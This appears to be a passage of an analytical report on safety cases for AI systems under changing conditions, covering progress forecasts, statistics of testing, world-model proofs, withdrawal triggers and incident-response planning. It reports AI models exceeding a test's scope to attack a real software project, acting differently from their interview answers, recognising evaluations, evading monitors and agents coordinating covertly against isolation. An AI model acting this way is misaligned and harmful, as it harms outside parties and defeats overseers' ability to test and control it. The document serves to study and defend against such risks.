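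Some evidence suggests slower change elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research group, found that acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. Todd and most other forecasters were also right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now. A developer therefore shouldn't simply use 3.6 months as the pace of change for a medical or legal system, but the record of past forecasts is a reason to distrust low estimates of that pace.

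AI may also be speeding up AI progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The evidence is hard for outsiders to assess. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A regulator setting an expiry date would probably need to see that evidence.

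### Models that recognise a test

A failure rate measured in testing is useful only if the system behaves in much the same way in deployment. If a model can always distinguish testing from deployment, some feature of its inputs separates the two perfectly. The total variation distance between the testing and deployment distributions is then 1, however similar the tasks are otherwise, so no ambiguity set centered on the testing distribution with a radius below 1 contains the deployment distribution.

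The opposite mistake led to an incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, in a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project, while its written reasoning described the project's maintainer as part of the simulation. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

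*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the scenario with simulated tools and no internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue. They also asked the model about the situation separately.

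After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but its conduct didn't change. Even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. A section in the summary telling it not to attack had a large effect, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions, so good answers in an interview are weak evidence of good conduct during a long task.

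The investigators then built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how often models would go as far as attempting to deliver malicious code to an outside party:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not going through with an attack, in the model's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
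| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros at the bottom don't support the same safety claim. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked difficult, so its rate could rise in an environment where attacks are easier, and more capable successors could also have a higher rate.

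The improvement in Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognising the test. A test can also make a model look less aligned than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it might attack less often in a situation it took to be real.

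A good test result can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises when it is being tested. If a model passes all 100 independent tests, its failure rate is below 3% with 95% confidence. But if it recognises 90 of them as tests, and always behaves well when it does, only the other ten provide evidence about how it behaves in situations it doesn't recognise as tests. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate in those situations is 26%.

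Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning. This seems right, because Mythos 5 did so when its targets were real. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model has recognised that it is being tested. A developer could reduce this problem by collecting evidence from real use, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning might miss the worst cases. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning appeared to justify it.

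### Surroundings that respond to the system

This report has so far treated the drift rate as external to the system, but a successful system also changes what people ask of it. If users learn that system A handles routine tasks well, they may bring it harder ones, which raises the share of novel tasks. Attackers respond too. If an operator publishes an alarm's threshold, attackers learn how far they can go without setting it off.

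Agents can also become part of each other's environment. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, although they were meant to be isolated from one another, and that together they pursued goals none could have achieved alone.

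Testing agents one at a time can't reveal this risk. Suppose each of 700 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of starting a harmful plan, so the chance that at least one does is about 50%. If the agents are isolated, each one that starts a plan acts alone, and the expected number is 0.7. If they can communicate and every agent joins any plan it reads about, there is about a 50% chance that all 700 take part. A test of a single agent would give the same result in both cases, because its chance of starting a plan is the same.

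Communication between agents also undermines the statistics behind these guarantees. The doubling window and many conformal guarantees require cases that are independent or at least exchangeable, and 700 agents reading the same messages may provide little more evidence than one. Adaptive conformal inference still achieves its long-run average error rate, but a coordinated attack would add only one day of errors to that average, regardless of how much harm it caused.

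### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes replacing most of this reliance on testing with proof. The approach combines a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. Such a proof can cover every input the world model describes, including ones no tester thought of. It would also hold for a system that can tell when it is being tested, provided the proof is about the system itself and not a sample of its behaviour.

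But the result can't be more certain than the world model:

probability of harm ≤ probability of harm if the model is right + probability that the model is wrong

If the verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the world model leaves out something important, the total bound on the probability of harm is about one in a thousand. Improving the proof to one in a billion would hardly change that bound. In practice, the guarantee depends on whether anyone can build a good enough model of a setting that includes people, markets and other AI systems.

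Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that these guarantees carry over in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*. They criticize reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Its usual formal model, the Markov decision process, has a fixed set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They argue that researchers who use this model typically assume that deployment will be like training and stay that way, and so rule out in advance the events that matter most in an open world.

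Lehman and colleagues call the missing element Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty that nobody can quantify. Their example, from John Kay and Mervyn King, is the invention of the wheel. Nobody could have estimated its probability beforehand, because describing the wheel would have meant inventing it. They add that training a system hard against anticipated risks can make it more fragile to unanticipated ones. They compare this to the 2007 mortgage crisis, when lenders relied on models that wrongly ruled out large numbers of borrowers defaulting together.

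The difficulty for a developer is with events that nobody has conceived of. The economist Milton Friedman's objection to Knight's distinction doesn't help much here, because he held that we can treat people as if they gave a probability to every conceivable event. A more serious objection is that larger models trained on more varied data may cope with surprises anyway. Lehman and colleagues think it optimistic to expect this as a by-product of training. Models have improved a great deal since Lehman and colleagues wrote, and may well handle more surprises than they expected, but better performance doesn't amount to a guarantee.

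Their criticism applies to some methods more than others. An info-gap analyst has to name the uncertain quantity, and a user of distributionally robust optimization has to define the space of possible situations. The guarantee for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent requires the true world to be among the agent's models. Adaptive conformal inference requires no assumption about how outcomes are generated, but only because its guarantee is so weak.

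Lehman and colleagues recommend learning from evolution, which continually produces varied organisms and eliminates those that can't cope with unfamiliar conditions. This selection works through failure, and most lineages go extinct. It could suit small trials in which a failed system does little damage, but it's a poor way to find out which system is safe to run a power grid.

### What a safety case can claim

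A safety case can make a limited claim instead of covering the open world, and it can specify who will check that the limits still hold. Each of the methods could support a different part of a safety case for system B.

The info-gap robustness ĥ (0.36 for B) can serve as a margin when combined with separate evidence that the novel share will stay within it.

A developer can declare a DRO radius as an operating range. With a radius of 0.20, for example, B may be used only while the novel share is at most 0.25, which gives a worst-case failure rate of 0.725%. The operator can enforce this limit, rather than assume it will hold, by sending excess novel tasks to people. But the operator has to recognise the novel tasks. If half of them look routine, a counted share of 0.25 means a true share of 0.50, and B fails on 1.15% of tasks.

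Adaptive checks can serve as conditions for continued operation. B's permission to operate could lapse each week unless new records show that the novel share and the failure rate are within their limits. The permission should end if the records are late or missing, since having no reported problems may only mean that nobody has looked. UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles, already requires measurements of this kind.

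### Expiry dates and the power to withdraw

Passing the limit is too late a trigger, because detecting a change, deciding what to do and withdrawing the system all take time. If the drift never exceeds Δ, review has to begin at the latest when the novel share reaches:

trigger = limit − Δ × total response time

| Total response time | Fastest drift per week | Trigger for A | Trigger for B |
|---|---|---|---|
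| 1 week | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 week | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 4 weeks | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 4 weeks | 0.1 | None | 0.01 |

In the last row, A has no possible trigger, and B's trigger is below the 0.05 share B starts with. Neither system should be released on those terms, even though both pass their tests comfortably. Cutting the response time to one week makes both releasable without changing either system. Detection alone can take weeks when an operator labels only a small share of cases, so faster monitoring may help more than a slightly better model.

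Developers also have some control over Δ. They can admit new groups of customers gradually, delay new tools, and keep agents from communicating. These measures reduce the sudden jumps that a weekly count would miss, although the rest of the world will still change. A new model version, a new tool, a connection to other agents, or a serious incident at another company should probably trigger an immediate review. The case also needs an expiry date, to allow for changes that no trigger covers.

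The current policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain some of this. According to Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, each company sets capability levels at which stricter safeguards apply, names who decides, and commits to halt or withhold deployment if the safeguards are missing. The required documents include safety case assessments.

Most of these triggers depend on the model's capabilities. If a model stays the same while its users, attackers or neighbouring agents change, it might never set off a trigger, even when its guarantee no longer holds. Mengesha wants some triggers to depend on effects on society, and points to situations that current policies leave unclear, such as a model that copies itself out of the company's control but fails to improve itself.

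One condition in Anthropic's proposals depends on events outside the company. The required safeguards can become weaker if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Mengesha credits this for being conditional and open, but notes that it relaxes a commitment. A practical argument for it is that one company's restraint achieves less if a competitor releases the same capability anyway. But it also means that protection can fall just as drift makes the environment more dangerous.

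Being able to withdraw a system only helps if someone can do it in practice. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but can't recall one that people have downloaded. Hospitals or utilities may also come to depend on a system so heavily that stopping it would cause harm too. A safety case should therefore name who can withdraw the system without the sales department's consent, and what will replace it. Operators should also test the withdrawal in advance, because otherwise they can only guess the response time in the formula.

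### When prevention fails

Even very reliable prevention fails if there are enough attempts. If safeguards stop each dangerous event with 99% probability, the chance that at least one of 100 independent events gets through is 63%. Mengesha accepts that prevention still deserves the most investment where the risk is existential, but argues that extra effort may now achieve more in response than in prevention.

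People in other fields agree beforehand on whom to notify in an emergency and what the terms mean, so they don't have to negotiate during it. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents.

For AI, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a library of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would look for gaps and conflicting plans. To discourage empty promises, organisations could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

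In the July incident at AISI, a useful filing might have specified who contacts an outside maintainer when a model under test attacks their project, and within how many hours. That plan wouldn't depend on knowing why the model attacked or how likely an attack was. When nobody knows the rate of change, the main advantage of preparing responses is that the same phone list and shutdown procedure can work for many different failures.

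Companies have reasons to resist making good response plans. Everyone benefits from a good response, but the companies that slow down or keep staff on standby bear the costs. Vague plans also leave managers more freedom. False alarms damage credibility, and harm builds up when real problems are missed. Mengesha suggests rewarding those who file good plans, for example with access to public computing resources, but the case rests on comparisons with fields that had decades of incidents to learn from.

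Like a world model, the registry would also leave out scenarios that nobody has thought of. Drills would help if they included surprises from outside the library. A response also has to be faster than the harm, so if a failure becomes irreversible within minutes, even a well-rehearsed plan may only prevent the next failure.
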